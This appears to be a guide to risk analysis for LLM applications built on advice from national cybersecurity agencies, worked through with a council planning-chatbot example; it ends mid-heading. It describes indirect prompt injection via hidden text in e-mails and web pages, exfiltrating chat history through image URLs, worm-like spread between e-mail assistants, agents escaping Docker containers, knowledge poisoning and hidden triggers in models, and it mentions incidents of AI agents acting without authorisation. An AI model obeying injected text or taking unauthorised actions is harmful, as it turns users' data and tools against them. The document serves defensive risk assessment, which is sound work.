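# Risk analysis for applications built on large language models: what national cybersecurity agencies advise

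## What security agencies have advised since 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to a text input, the prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. By itself, an LLM only returns text. An LLM application is software that sends inputs to an LLM and uses its outputs, often with access to data and other programs. This access made LLMs a concern for cybersecurity agencies. For example, a bad answer that would mislead one reader in a chat window can become an e-mail to a stranger if the application controls a mailbox.

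In July 2023, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned of a weakness it called intrinsic to applications with built-in LLMs and told developers to carry out a systematic risk analysis. Agencies in France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Singapore have since published their own advice. Understanding most of that advice requires knowing how the weakness works.

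### Data and instructions in one text

An office worker might connect a chatbot to her mailbox and a web browser, then ask it to summarise the morning's e-mail and look up a supplier's delivery times on the supplier's website. The application fetches the messages and the web page and combines them with the developer's standing instructions and her request in one long text. The LLM receives this text and returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, a function it can call through the application, such as sending an e-mail or querying a database. If the LLM requests a tool, the application runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back for another round.

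Suppose one of the messages comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to the assistant, in white letters on a white background, to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The worker doesn't see the instruction, but the LLM receives it as text in the same sequence as her question. A developer can label the message as untrusted, and vendors train their models to give such labels weight, but the label is also text and works only because of that training. The BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), the English translation of the July warning, traces the problem to an ambiguity that LLMs have inherited from ordinary language, in which people use the same sentences to inform and to command.

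Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it into the application and indirect if it sits in content the application reads, like the white sentence in the stranger's e-mail. A direct attacker works in their own session, usually to get around content rules or read the developer's hidden instructions. An indirect injection harms a user who has done nothing unusual, and the attacker doesn't need an account with the application. The office chatbot's possible attackers include anyone who can e-mail the worker or edit a page she might ask about.

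### Where the concern came from

The agencies learned of indirect injection from a small group in Saarbrücken. In mid-February 2023, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of the IT company sequire technology approached researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, and suggested that applications with built-in LLMs could be attacked through the data they read. According to Koltermann (2023), *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation*, the first experiments succeeded and the group wrote up its findings within a week. It later confirmed that the attacks worked on real products, after Microsoft had released Bing Chat and OpenAI had released GPT-4.

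Security researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They argued that an LLM processing untrusted text is much like a computer running untrusted code, and then went through the ways an attacker could deliver such text.

An attacker can plant malicious instructions on a public page for a search to retrieve, and use search-engine tricks to raise the page's ranking. Planting instructions on a page worked against the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers found that the instructions influenced the model even when they were invisible to the user. An attacker can also send the instructions by e-mail, where an assistant or an automated spam filter will read them, or trick users into entering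 them, for instance by hiding a prompt in a snippet that people copy from a website and paste into ChatGPT. To make detection harder, attackers can use a short injection that instructs the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, encode the instructions, or hide them in images.

Greshake and his co-authors sorted the possible results by the harm done because they expected attack techniques to change faster than harms. Their categories are theft of information, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. In the malware category, an e-mail assistant that both reads and sends messages could receive an injection, act on it and mail copies to other people's assistants, spreading it like a computer worm.

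Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They described their observations as qualitative. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed against a given product, which is half of what a risk analysis has to estimate. The researchers also reported the flaws to vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Koltermann reported that by mid-August 2023 the vendors had not managed to fix them fully.

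### What a risk analysis contains

A risk analysis is a structured estimate of what can go wrong with a system, how likely and how bad it would be, and what the owner should do about it. Its terms are older than LLMs, and the office chatbot example is enough to explain them.

An asset is anything the organisation wants to protect, which here includes the contents of the mailbox, the ability to send mail in the worker's name and the accuracy of the summaries she relies on. A threat is an event that could harm an asset, such as the hidden sentence causing the chatbot to forward an invoice. Likelihood is how probable the threat is over some period, given who might attempt it and how much effort it takes. Damage is what the organisation loses if the threat occurs, whether money, confidentiality, working time or reputation. Risk combines likelihood and damage.

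A safeguard lowers either the likelihood or the impact of an attack. Suppose the developer removes the chatbot's ability to send mail. Strangers can still send hidden instructions, and the LLM may still follow them, so an injection is as likely as before. But the chatbot can no longer forward the invoice, and the worst remaining outcomes are a false summary or a leak by some other route. An organisation can therefore reduce the risk considerably by changing what the application can do, even without preventing prompt injection. The risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place is the residual risk, and somebody with the authority to decide has to accept it, add more safeguards or drop the feature.

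### The BSI warning of July 2023

The BSI had already written about indirect injection in its first paper on LLMs, *Große KI-Sprachmodelle*, published on 3 May 2023 for industry and public authorities. Koltermann presents that paper as a consequence of the February findings from Saarbrücken. The warning followed on 18 July, with an English translation dated 21 July. The BSI said it was returning to the subject because working demonstrations of the attack were multiplying online while companies were rapidly building LLMs into their products. It also quoted OpenAI, which had conceded on 13 June that untrusted data from a tool's output could make a model perform unintended actions.

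The warning first describes ways to hide instructions from people. An attacker can set text on a web page in font size zero, hide it in a video transcript or write it in a character code that an LLM reads easily but a human does not. A web server can also recognise a chatbot's request and return different content from what a person's browser would show. The BSI therefore considered that users usually cannot detect the attack by checking the sources themselves.

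The BSI then set out consequences for three kinds of use, all of them taken from working demonstrations:

- If an LLM summarises or analyses text from outside, an attacker can steer the result.
- If a chatbot opens web pages, an attacker can manipulate its answers, cause it to make legally questionable statements, or have it urge the user to click a malicious link or type in credit card details. If the chatbot can call up web pages or display external images, the attacker can extract sensitive parts of the chat history. With further plugins, meaning add-ons that give a chatbot more tools, it might read and summarise the user's recent e-mails for the attacker or publish private source code.
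- If an autonomous agent runs on a local machine in a Docker container, an attacker can break out of the container and take full administrator rights over the machine. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out a series of actions with little or no approval of each step, and a Docker container is a packaged environment that is supposed to keep a program apart from the rest of the computer.

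In the chat-history case, an injected instruction can make the chatbot show an image from the web and write the user's private text into the image's address. When the application fetches the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server, without anyone having to click on anything.

The BSI called the risks serious and the examples credible, and said it had reproduced some of them itself. It also said it knew of no reliable and lasting mitigation "that does not also significantly limit functionality". For example, a chatbot that reads no outside content faces little risk from indirect injection, but it cannot summarise e-mail. Developers in 2023 could therefore protect an application by removing features, and each had to decide how much functionality to give up.

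In the BSI's view, nobody can judge in general how much effort an attack takes or how much harm it does, because both depend on what the particular application reads and can do. The agency therefore asked for a systematic risk analysis whenever someone integrates an LLM into an application, with an explicit assessment of indirect prompt injection. In a statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, the BSI repeated the request in more general terms, asking for a systematic risk analysis, specific to each use, where language models serve in critical areas.

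The measures in the warning are mostly about limiting the consequences of an attack:

- keep the LLM away from insecure sources;
- have a person check and authorise potentially critical actions before the application carries them out;
- restrict actions to ones that someone can reverse, or run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect;
- give the LLM only the actions and plugins that the use case requires;
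- commission penetration tests, or red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would, to get a better estimate of the risk;
- make users and developers aware of the limits of the technology.

The BSI put less emphasis on filters. Operators and manufacturers can use them to block known attacks, but variations are difficult to detect. The BSI also mentioned input validation and separate prompt roles for instructions and information, which researchers and vendors were discussing, but it did not endorse either. It acknowledged that no security best practices existed yet.

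Two of the measures the BSI recommended are weaker than they look, judging by its own warning. It recommended isolated environments, but it also described an attack that escapes from a container. It recommended human authorisation, then cautioned that a manipulated chatbot may argue convincingly for approving a malicious action. Both measures are still useful, and human checks can also catch wrong decisions that LLMs make when nobody is attacking them. But a risk analysis is incomplete if its only answer is "a person approves it" or "it runs in a sandbox".

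The bigger gap is that the BSI told developers to analyse the risk but gave them no method, meaning no scale for likelihood, no categories of damage and no threshold for acceptance. This is understandable in a warning of a few pages, but a developer who wanted to comply in the summer of 2023 had to find a procedure elsewhere.

### Who has published what

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) next described prompt injection and data poisoning, the corruption of the data that a model learns from, according to Vumetric's *UK’s NCSC Warns Against Cybersecurity Attacks on AI* (2023). Vumetric's summary compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form and the database runs them. Both attacks exploit a mixture of data and commands. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the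 database separately, but an LLM offers no such separation. The NCSC devoted a post to this difference in December 2025.

In late 2023 the agencies began to publish longer documents. Several, including those from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, cover an AI system from design to operation and treat prompt injection as one threat among many. The BSI's catalogue of generative AI risks, for companies and authorities considering using such models in their work, goes into more detail on individual threats. The 2025 papers are narrower. One, by the BSI and ANSSI, applies zero trust design to LLM systems, so that no user, component or request is trusted by default and each access is checked. Another covers evasion attacks, the BSI's term for any attack at run time that uses crafted input to change a model's behaviour, including prompt injection. *US,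 Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) also mentions allied guidance on protecting AI data and on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

In 2026 the agencies turned to AI agents. On 1 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and five partner agencies released joint guidance (CISA, 2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The NCSC added interim advice in August after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that formal guidance will replace it. The newest document, covered in Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, is for the companies that train the most advanced models.

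| Date | Agency | Title or subject | Audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | BSI | *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* | Industry and public authorities | Gives an overview of the opportunities and risks of LLMs |
| 18 July 2023 | BSI | *Indirect Prompt Injections* | Developers and users of LLM applications | Warns of the attack and asks for a risk analysis |
| By 1 September 2023 | UK NCSC | Prompt injection and data poisoning, as reported by Vumetric | Organisations using machine-learning models | Explains both attacks so that organisations can reduce the risk |
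| November 2023 | UK NCSC, CISA and partners | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | Providers of AI systems | Covers security from design to operation |
| January 2024 | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Organisations that use AI | Describes threats and ways to use AI securely |
| 2024, extended in 2025 | BSI | Catalogue of generative AI risks | Companies and authorities considering generative AI | Lists risks and countermeasures |
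| April 2024 | US National Security Agency (NSA) and partners | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Organisations running AI systems that others developed | Advises on secure deployment and operation |
| April 2024 | ANSSI | Security recommendations for generative AI systems (in French) | Organisations building or running generative AI | Recommends measures for each phase of a project |
| October 2024 | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* | Owners of AI systems | Covers security over the system's whole life |
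| January 2025 | UK government | *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* | Developers and operators of AI systems | Sets voluntary baseline principles |
| May 2025 | NSA and partners | *AI Data Security* | Organisations that train or run AI systems | Advises on protecting the data |
| August 2025 | BSI and ANSSI | Zero-trust design principles for LLM systems | Designers and operators of LLM systems | Limits what a compromised component can reach |
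| November 2025 | BSI | *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* | Developers and IT managers | Describes countermeasures |
| December 2025 | CISA and partners | AI in operational technology | Critical infrastructure operators | Advises on adding AI to control systems |
| December 2025 | UK NCSC | *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* | Developers and security staff | Explains why the older remedy does not carry over |
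| 1 May 2026 | CISA and five partner agencies | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Helps organisations assess and reduce the risks of agents |
| 20 August 2026 | UK NCSC | Interim advice on agents, as reported by Mascellino | Organisations building or operating agents | Gives practical controls until formal guidance is ready |
| October 2026 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA | Ten practices for AI incidents, as reported by Executive Gov | Developers of the most advanced models | Advises on incidents during training and evaluation |

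All of these documents are advice, and an organisation does not break the law merely by ignoring them. Its legal duties come from statutes, regulators and contracts. According to Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*, BSI president Claudia Plattner told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that incidents with uncontrolled agents call for regulation of AI makers that goes beyond voluntary commitments, and for a body that checks whether companies comply.

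## Setting up the analysis and describing the application

In 2017, six years before its warning, the BSI published a risk analysis method for IT systems of every kind. France, Singapore and the United Kingdom have their own procedures or requirements. An organisation can work with any of these, but they all depend on an accurate description of the application. For an LLM application, that description has to cover things an ordinary system inventory may leave out, such as who can write to the documents the model reads.

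### Choosing a procedure

The German method is BSI-Standard 200-3, part of IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's general scheme for information security. The BSI issued version 1.0 in October 2017. It has four steps:

1. List the threats. The team picks the relevant ones from 47 elementary threats in the BSI's catalogue and adds any that arise from the particular use.
2. Estimate how often each threat is likely to occur and how much damage it would do, and derive a risk category from the two.
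3. Decide how to treat each risk: avoid it, reduce it with safeguards, transfer it to someone else or accept it.
4. Add the new safeguards to the organisation's security plan.

The team rates each risk twice, once with the safeguards that already exist or are planned and once with the additional ones. Comparing the two ratings shows how much the additional safeguards reduce the risk. The BSI uses "risk analysis" to mean this whole process, while the international standard ISO 31000 uses it for only one step. A team with members in several countries should therefore agree on the meaning early.

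The BSI has already assessed the threats to ordinary systems and used that assessment to write standard modules of requirements. It asks for a separate risk analysis when a system has a high or very high need for protection, when the modules don't cover it adequately, or when the organisation uses it in a setting the scheme did not foresee. An LLM application will probably need a separate analysis even if its data need no special protection, because the modules were not designed for a program that may follow instructions in a stranger's document. The scheme also has an entry level, *Basis-Absicherung*, at which an organisation implements basic requirements and postpones all risk analyses. An organisation at that level would have to make an exception for its LLM application to do what the BSI asked in 2023.

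The BSI is replacing IT-Grundschutz with Grundschutz++. Puppe (2026), in *BSI publishes first guide for IT Basic Protection++*, reports that the new catalogue came out on 1 January 2026, that the first guide to the new method is for pilot projects only, and that the existing scheme remains valid until the end of 2028. BSI slides on the new scheme, the Deutscher Landkreistag's *Grundschutz++*, give October 2026 as the planned date for the final method and October 2031 for the end of certification under the old scheme. They place the risk assessment within the requirements analysis, so its results feed directly into the list of requirements the organisation must meet. An organisation starting now can still use 200-3, but it should keep its description of the application in a form it can carry over to Grundschutz++.

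ANSSI's *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024) gives France's EBIOS Risk Manager as an example of a suitable risk analysis method. In its five workshops, participants set the scope and check basic security, identify who might attack and what they would want, work out the attackers' routes through suppliers and partners, describe the technical steps of each attack, and choose safeguards. The method suits LLM applications, which often depend on an outside supplier and on text from people the organisation doesn't know. But its scenarios concern deliberate attacks, so a team using it has to deal separately with the harmful answers a chatbot can give when nobody has attacked it.

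Singapore's procedure is the shortest. In its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, the Cyber Security Agency tells system owners to assess the risks, decide which to address first, choose and implement measures, and evaluate the remaining risk. A companion guide offers possible measures, and the agency has since written an addendum on agents. A small team with no risk process could start with this procedure, though it would have to settle many details itself.

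Under one of the thirteen principles in the UK's voluntary code of practice, developers and system operators should evaluate the threats to their AI system and manage the risks, and do so again when someone adds or changes a setting. The code sets out this duty more than a method for fulfilling it. ETSI, a European standards organisation, based its technical specification TS 104 223 on the code. The British government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the company Kainos, to write a guide on how to meet the code. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* allows organisations to use solutions other than its examples. In the guide, "regularly" can mean continuous, daily or weekly action for a high-risk system, and quarterly or annual action for a low-risk one. The guide doesn't cover how to verify that an organisation has complied.

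An organisation that already has a working risk process should generally keep it and add what is specific to LLMs. The BSI accepts another established method, or an adapted one, where that fits better. Using the same method for all systems lets managers compare the risks of a chatbot with those of a payroll system, for example. The UK code can then serve as a checklist alongside that method.

### Decisions to make before the analysis

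BSI-Standard 200-3 requires management to approve a policy on handling risk before the analysis begins. The policy sets out when an analysis is compulsory, which method to use, who is responsible for each part, who owns each risk, what level of risk is acceptable and when the team must redo the analysis. This order matters for LLM projects because, if nobody has set the acceptance criteria beforehand, the people who want to launch the chatbot may choose a threshold that it happens to meet.

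The organisation also has to establish which security duties are its own. The company that trained the model can't handle all of them, because it doesn't know which documents and tools its customer will connect. Sotiropoulos addresses his guide particularly to developers and system operators. In his first scenario, an organisation develops a chatbot on someone else's model, which it reaches through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs. Although the organisation didn't train the model, it is still a developer because it decides what the chatbot is for and what it connects to.

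ANSSI calls this arrangement shared responsibility and wants the risk analysis to cover it during training, deployment and production, when people use the system. For each phase, the team should record who supplies the model, who hosts it, who configures it and who has subcontracted work to whom. The team may find that nobody is responsible for some tasks. For example, a supplier may expect its customer to check what the chatbot sends to other programs, while the customer believes the supplier's filters do that.

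### What to write down

ANSSI recommends starting the risk analysis before anyone trains the model. For an organisation that buys a finished model, the equivalent moment is before it connects the model to its data. The agency asks the team to:

- map everything linked to the model, including software libraries, data sources and connected applications;
- identify the parts that will process the organisation's data, especially data in users' questions;
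- work out how responsibilities and subcontracting will be divided in each phase;
- identify the direct and indirect effects of wrong or malicious answers;
- consider the security of the training data.

In February 2025, ANSSI and agencies from other countries published a follow-up paper, *Building Trust in AI through a Cyber Risk-Based Approach*, which gives mapping similar weight. It recommends mapping the supply chain, tracking connections between AI systems and other systems, and matching each AI system's autonomy to the results of the risk analysis.

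One of Sotiropoulos's examples can illustrate the mapping. A local council develops a chatbot that advises residents on planning applications and also handles them. Suppose the council uses a hosted model and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document store and passes the passages it finds to the LLM with the user's question.

The description begins with the application's purpose and users. The purpose should be specific enough to decide later whether the chatbot needs a particular tool, such as "It explains the planning rules to residents and tells applicants the status of their case" rather than "A chatbot for planning". The users are residents, but the council should also list the developers, administrators and auditors who have access, since ANSSI includes all of them in its picture of the architecture. If the service is open to the public, ANSSI says the analysis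 must also consider the threat of possible damage to the organisation's reputation.

Next, the team follows one request through the system. A resident types a question, which an input filter may check. The application then searches a vector database, which stores passages as lists of numbers so that software can find those close in meaning to the question. The application adds the passages to the prompt and sends it to the model. An output filter may check the response before the application shows it to the resident or calls a tool. ANSSI presents this sequence as only one option, and an application may lack some of the parts.

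The resident's question therefore differs from the text that reaches the model. ANSSI wants the system to log both, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The distinction is just as useful when describing the application, because a team that records only what users type will miss indirect injections.

For each data source, the team should record who can read it and who can write to it. Council staff write the planning policies, but the application files contain plans and letters from applicants, architects and neighbours, even though they are stored on a council server. ANSSI recommends mapping all external data sources and assessing how far the organisation trusts each one. For the council, these must include the text from outsiders in its own files.

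According to ANSSI, an organisation cannot manage users' access rights to data it has used to train a model, but it can manage them for documents the application retrieves while running, if the storage software allows this. The council should therefore not train the model on confidential case files if residents will use the chatbot. If the application retrieves the files instead, the council can restrict each search to those the resident is allowed to see.

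A tool's entry should cover what the tool does, whose account it uses, which records it can reach and whether someone can undo its actions. ANSSI wants the team to document and approve every interaction with other applications. It also says an AI system must not automatically carry out critical actions, such as making bank transactions, publishing content or creating privileged user accounts. Changing the status of a planning case could have legal effects, so the council would have reason to treat it as critical too.

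The description needs separate entries for outputs. The chatbot's text may go to a resident's browser, into an e-mail or into the software that case officers use. ANSSI warns about content that an AI system automatically generates for another application, such as a response containing a malicious link. The other application may treat the text as the council's own. The entries should also cover wrong answers, which can cause harm without an attacker. If the chatbot gives a resident the wrong deadline for an objection, the resident may lose the chance to object.

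The finished inventory might look like this:

| Part | Who can write to it or change it | What the chatbot can do with it | What the team should note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Any resident | Receives questions | A direct injection can enter here |
| Planning policies | Council staff | Searches and quotes them | Staff accounts need protection |
| Application files | Applicants, architects and neighbours | Searches and summarises them | An indirect injection can enter here |
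| Hosted model | The supplier | Sends it the complete prompt | The supplier receives personal data |
| Case database | Council staff, and the chatbot through a tool | Looks up and changes a case's status | An injection could alter an official record |
| E-mail tool | Council administrators | Writes to applicants | A false message would carry the council's name |

Once the inventory is complete, the team can draw the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. An architect's letter crosses one boundary when the application copies it into the prompt. If the model then requests a change of status, the request crosses another on its way to the case database. The model may have based that request on the letter, and the database cannot detect whether it did. It is therefore safest to trust a request from the model no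 more than the least trusted text in the prompt.

Similarly, in an example from BSI-Standard 200-3, a server that runs several programs has the same need for protection as the program that needs it most. If the chatbot can read a confidential file, the team should rate the chatbot's need for protection at least as high as the file's, even if most questions are harmless.

### Hosted or self-run

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the application sends it each prompt over the internet. The organisation can instead run a model itself, in its own data centre or on rented machines. ANSSI's basic rule is that the hosting must match the confidentiality and integrity the project needs.

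ANSSI compares sending a document to a service open to the general public with putting it in storage that belongs to the provider. In April 2024 it noted that most of these services collected what users sent and used it to improve their models, so it tells organisations not to give them personal data, passwords, or contractual, legal or financial data. Terms differ between products and have changed since, so the council has to read its own contract. For public cloud hosting, ANSSI recommends a provider with the French security qualification SecNumCloud if the data are sensitive, the system is critical to the organisation or the users are not trusted. A public chatbot that reads planning files would meet at least two of those conditions.

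An organisation that runs the model itself keeps control of its prompts but has more to secure. Model files in some formats can execute code when a program loads them. ANSSI advises organisations to forbid pickle, one such format, and use safer ones such as safetensors. It also recommends regular checks that nobody has altered the model files, separate environments for training, deployment and production, and graphics processors that are not shared with other business applications. A small council may do all this less well than a large supplier would.

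Some risks stay the same wherever the model runs. Whoever trained the model could have made it respond harmfully to a particular prompt, and hosting it elsewhere doesn't remove that behaviour. ANSSI suggests auditing a third party's model or keeping it out of critical applications. Indirect injection also remains a risk, since it depends on the text in the prompt. The choice of hosting mainly determines who can see the data and who has to maintain the system.

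ANSSI's recommendations lead to several questions for a prospective supplier:

- Does the supplier store prompts and responses, for how long, and does it train models on them?
- How does it encrypt the data, keep customers apart and delete what it no longer needs?
- Who trained the model, on what data, and can the customer have it audited?
- Which connections and access rights are switched on by default?
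- How much notice does the supplier give before it changes the model or adds a feature?

The last question matters because a supplier can make the description wrong without the customer doing anything.

### How the description goes wrong

Adding tools after launch can make the original risk rating outdated. Suppose that the council's chatbot could at first only look up the status of a case, and the team rated the damage from an injection as low. Six months later, a developer lets it change the status as well. An attacker can now do much more damage with the same letter. ANSSI requires approval for privileged operations, which include connecting the system to another application, retraining the model, changing its data sets and moving it to a different host. Whoever approves a new connection should consult the risk analysis, and the old rating should be treated as invalid until someone has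 revised it.

Document stores are easy to misclassify because teams tend to judge them by location. A shared drive, a support mailbox or a folder of job applications looks internal on a network diagram, though outsiders wrote much of what it contains. For each kind of document, the team should ask who wrote the text and how it got there. ANSSI strongly recommends limiting or even prohibiting automated actions when an AI system handles input the organisation doesn't control, and gives e-mail and data from the internet as examples. A team that has marked the mailbox as trusted will not apply that advice to it. The chatbot's own output can also hide where text came from. If the council saves the chatbot's summaries of application files in the policy folder, an instruction from an applicant's letter may survive in a summary, and the chatbot may later read it from a source marked as written by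 staff.

Suppliers also switch on features themselves. An update may give an office assistant access to a calendar or meeting recordings that it could not read when the team drew up the inventory. ANSSI advises checking access rights as soon as an organisation activates such a product, because the defaults may be too open, and then reviewing them regularly, for instance monthly, in case an update has changed what the product can access. A new connection can still stay open for weeks between monthly reviews. Where the product allows it, an administrator can keep new features off until someone has added them to the inventory and revised the ratings they affect.

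## Listing the threats with the BSI's catalogue

The 47 elementary threats in BSI-Standard 200-3 apply to IT systems in general. The BSI has collected additional threats to LLM applications in a separate catalogue, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), which describes 28 risks (R1 to R28) and 20 countermeasures (M1 to M20). The catalogue is intended as a basis for a risk analysis, which the organisation still has to carry out itself. The council with the planning chatbot already has its inventory, so it can go through the 28 risks and ask which could occur.

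### Checking the edition

The BSI first published the catalogue in May 2023 as a paper on LLMs. Version 1.1, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), moved all the countermeasures into one chapter and added a table linking them to the risks. Version 2.0, dated 17 January 2025, added image and video generators and ordered the entries by when they arise during a model's life.

No risk kept its number between the two editions, and neither did any of the 19 countermeasures in version 1.1. Both editions list 28 risks, so an analysis based on the old one can still look current. For example, an old file might contain the note "R25, treat with M11". In 2024, this meant containing indirect prompt injection by limiting the application's rights. Under the 2025 numbering, it means countering the theft of conversations and stored documents by running tests.

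Chapter 6.3 of version 2.0 matches the old risks to the new ones and shows that two had no predecessor: the poisoning of a document store (R18) and of software that prepares inputs for the model (R21). The chapter doesn't match the countermeasures, so anyone updating an old analysis has to match those by title. For example, limiting the application's rights moved from M11 to M17, and retrieval-augmented generation moved from M17 to M14. Logging and monitoring (M19) is new.

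The catalogue will probably change again. On its web page, *Generative AI Models* (2025), the BSI says that it updates the publication continuously and intends to cover more types of model, such as audio generators. A team should therefore write the version number next to every catalogue code it uses.

### Faults that need no attacker

The first nine risks arise during proper use, when nobody intends harm. The chatbot may invent a deadline for filing an objection (R4). The supplier may read residents' questions or use them for training (R2), or withdraw the model altogether (R1). A model that writes programs may reproduce security flaws from its training data or call outdated libraries (R6). Users may trust fluent answers too much and act on them without checking, which the catalogue calls automation bias (R8).

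Such faults concern the security team as well as whoever looks after quality, because a wrong deadline harms a resident equally whether the model invented it or an attacker planted it. Many attacks also exploit the same faults. Indirect injection, for instance, depends on the model confusing instructions with other text. Alt and colleagues list this confusion under R3 because it can also cause harm by accident. An architect might end a letter to the council with "Please inform all the neighbours". She is writing to the case officer, but a chatbot with an e-mail tool might send the messages itself. A filter for malicious text is unlikely to stop the letter, because the letter contains none.

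Attackers can also exploit facts that a model invents. In one of the catalogue's examples, an attacker asks an LLM how to solve a common programming problem, and the model recommends a software package that doesn't exist. The attacker publishes a malicious package under that name. When a developer later asks about the same problem, the model recommends the package again, and the developer installs it.

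The catalogue similarly links poor explainability (R7) to indirect prompt injection, because a user who can't see why the model gave an answer may not notice that an injection influenced it. Automation bias makes this worse, since a user who rarely questions answers is unlikely to look for the cause.

### Misuse of a working model

Risks R10 to R16 concern people who use a model to cause harm while it works as designed. The catalogue doesn't count this as an attack on the AI. For example, someone could have the council's chatbot write fifty objections to a neighbour's extension, each in a different style and under an invented name. This would combine fake content (R10) with faked identities (R11), and the council would have to process the objections.

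This group covers harm to the application itself as well as to other people. In remote code execution (R16), for example, an attacker runs commands on the application's own computer. Alt and colleagues describe a web application that solves mathematical problems by having an LLM write code and then running it. An attacker words a problem so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database, and the application then runs that code.

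### Poisoning, privacy and evasion attacks

The remaining twelve risks are attacks on the AI itself. Poisoning attacks (R17 to R21) corrupt the model or something it depends on, such as its training data. Knowledge poisoning (R18), in which an attacker changes the documents the model consults, is the easiest of these to picture for an organisation that uses a finished model. Someone with a stolen staff password could shorten the objection period in a planning policy from four weeks to two, and the chatbot would quote the false period and correctly cite the document.

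Knowledge poisoning differs from indirect injection because the planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. A filter that searches documents for commands to the model would therefore not flag the policy. Retrieval-augmented generation can reduce invented answers, but it also creates this risk. The catalogue gives it as an example of a countermeasure that introduces a new risk.

Privacy attacks (R22 to R25) extract information such as personal data or company secrets. A resident might get the chatbot to reveal its standing instructions or passages from another applicant's file (R25). Alt and colleagues advise assuming that a model can show its users anything it can access, which is another reason to restrict each search to files the resident is allowed to see.

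Embedding inversion (R23) is another privacy attack. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a passage in the vector database. An attacker who obtains these numbers, along with enough examples of texts and their embeddings, can train a model to reconstruct the original passages. The council's inventory has no entry for the vector database, although every search goes through it. The team should add one and protect the database as carefully as the original letters.

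Evasion attacks (R26 to R28) manipulate the input while the application is running. A resident may type instructions that make the chatbot promise a planning permit (R26). If an LLM sorts or moderates content, an author may disguise a hateful post with small changes that other people hardly notice (R27). In an indirect prompt injection (R28), an applicant hides an instruction in a letter, such as one to mark the case as approved. The BSI has since published a separate guide to countermeasures against evasion attacks.

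### From 28 risks to the council's own list

The team starts by removing only the risks that a fact in the application's description rules out. A risk that merely seems unlikely stays on the list until the team estimates its likelihood. For example, a resident could ask the planning chatbot to write malware (R14). Few criminals would choose a council website for that, so the risk can stay on the list with a low rating.

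The council can remove three risks. Nobody runs the chatbot's text as code, which rules out R6 and R16, and the council doesn't use an LLM to classify content, which rules out R27. R6 and R16 don't apply if the model only fills in a case number and a status on a fixed form, but they do if it writes the database query itself and the application runs it. R27 would apply if the council installed an LLM as an input filter. The team should record the reason next to each removed risk, so that whoever changes the application later can check whether it still holds.

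Another six risks (R9, R17, R19, R20, R22 and R24) concern how the supplier trains and protects its model. The council can do little about them directly, but it should keep them on its list, since a hidden trigger in the supplier's model would affect the chatbot too. It can turn them into questions for the supplier. The catalogue's criteria for selecting a model (M1) cover where the training data comes from, the security of components along the supply chain and the risks that remain after the supplier's precautions.

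That leaves nineteen risks for the council to handle. The team now assigns each one to a phase and a person. The catalogue divides a model's life into planning, data collection, development and operation. For an organisation that buys a finished model, the data phase can mean filling the document store, and development can mean building and testing the application around the model. Part of the list might then look like this:

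| Risk | How it could arise at the council | Phase for the first safeguard | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, dependency on the supplier | The supplier withdraws the model | Planning | Purchasing manager |
| R4, poor output quality | The chatbot invents a deadline | Development | Planning department |
| R8, automation bias | A case officer copies a wrong summary into a decision | Operation | Head of planning |
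| R18, knowledge poisoning | Someone alters a planning policy | Data | Owner of the document store |
| R23, embedding inversion | Someone copies the vector database | Planning | Database administrator |
| R25, extraction of stored information | A resident obtains another applicant's file | Data | Application developer |
| R28, indirect prompt injection | A letter makes the chatbot change a case's status | Planning | Owner of the case database |

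The table lists R28 under planning because that is when the council decides whether the chatbot can change a status at all. The attack comes later, when the letter arrives during operation.

The catalogue marks each countermeasure with the letters D, O and U for developers, operators and users, and a team has to replace these letters with names. "Developer" covers both the company that trains a model and anyone who configures it for a particular use, so D can mean either the supplier or the council's own programmer. Two of the markings don't fit this application well. The catalogue marks limiting an application's rights (M17) for operators and users, although a programmer often chooses the account a tool uses. It marks reviewing outputs (M20) for users alone, but the users of a public chatbot are residents, who may not know enough to check a planning deadline. The council should give that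 task to its case officers.

### Reading the row for indirect prompt injection

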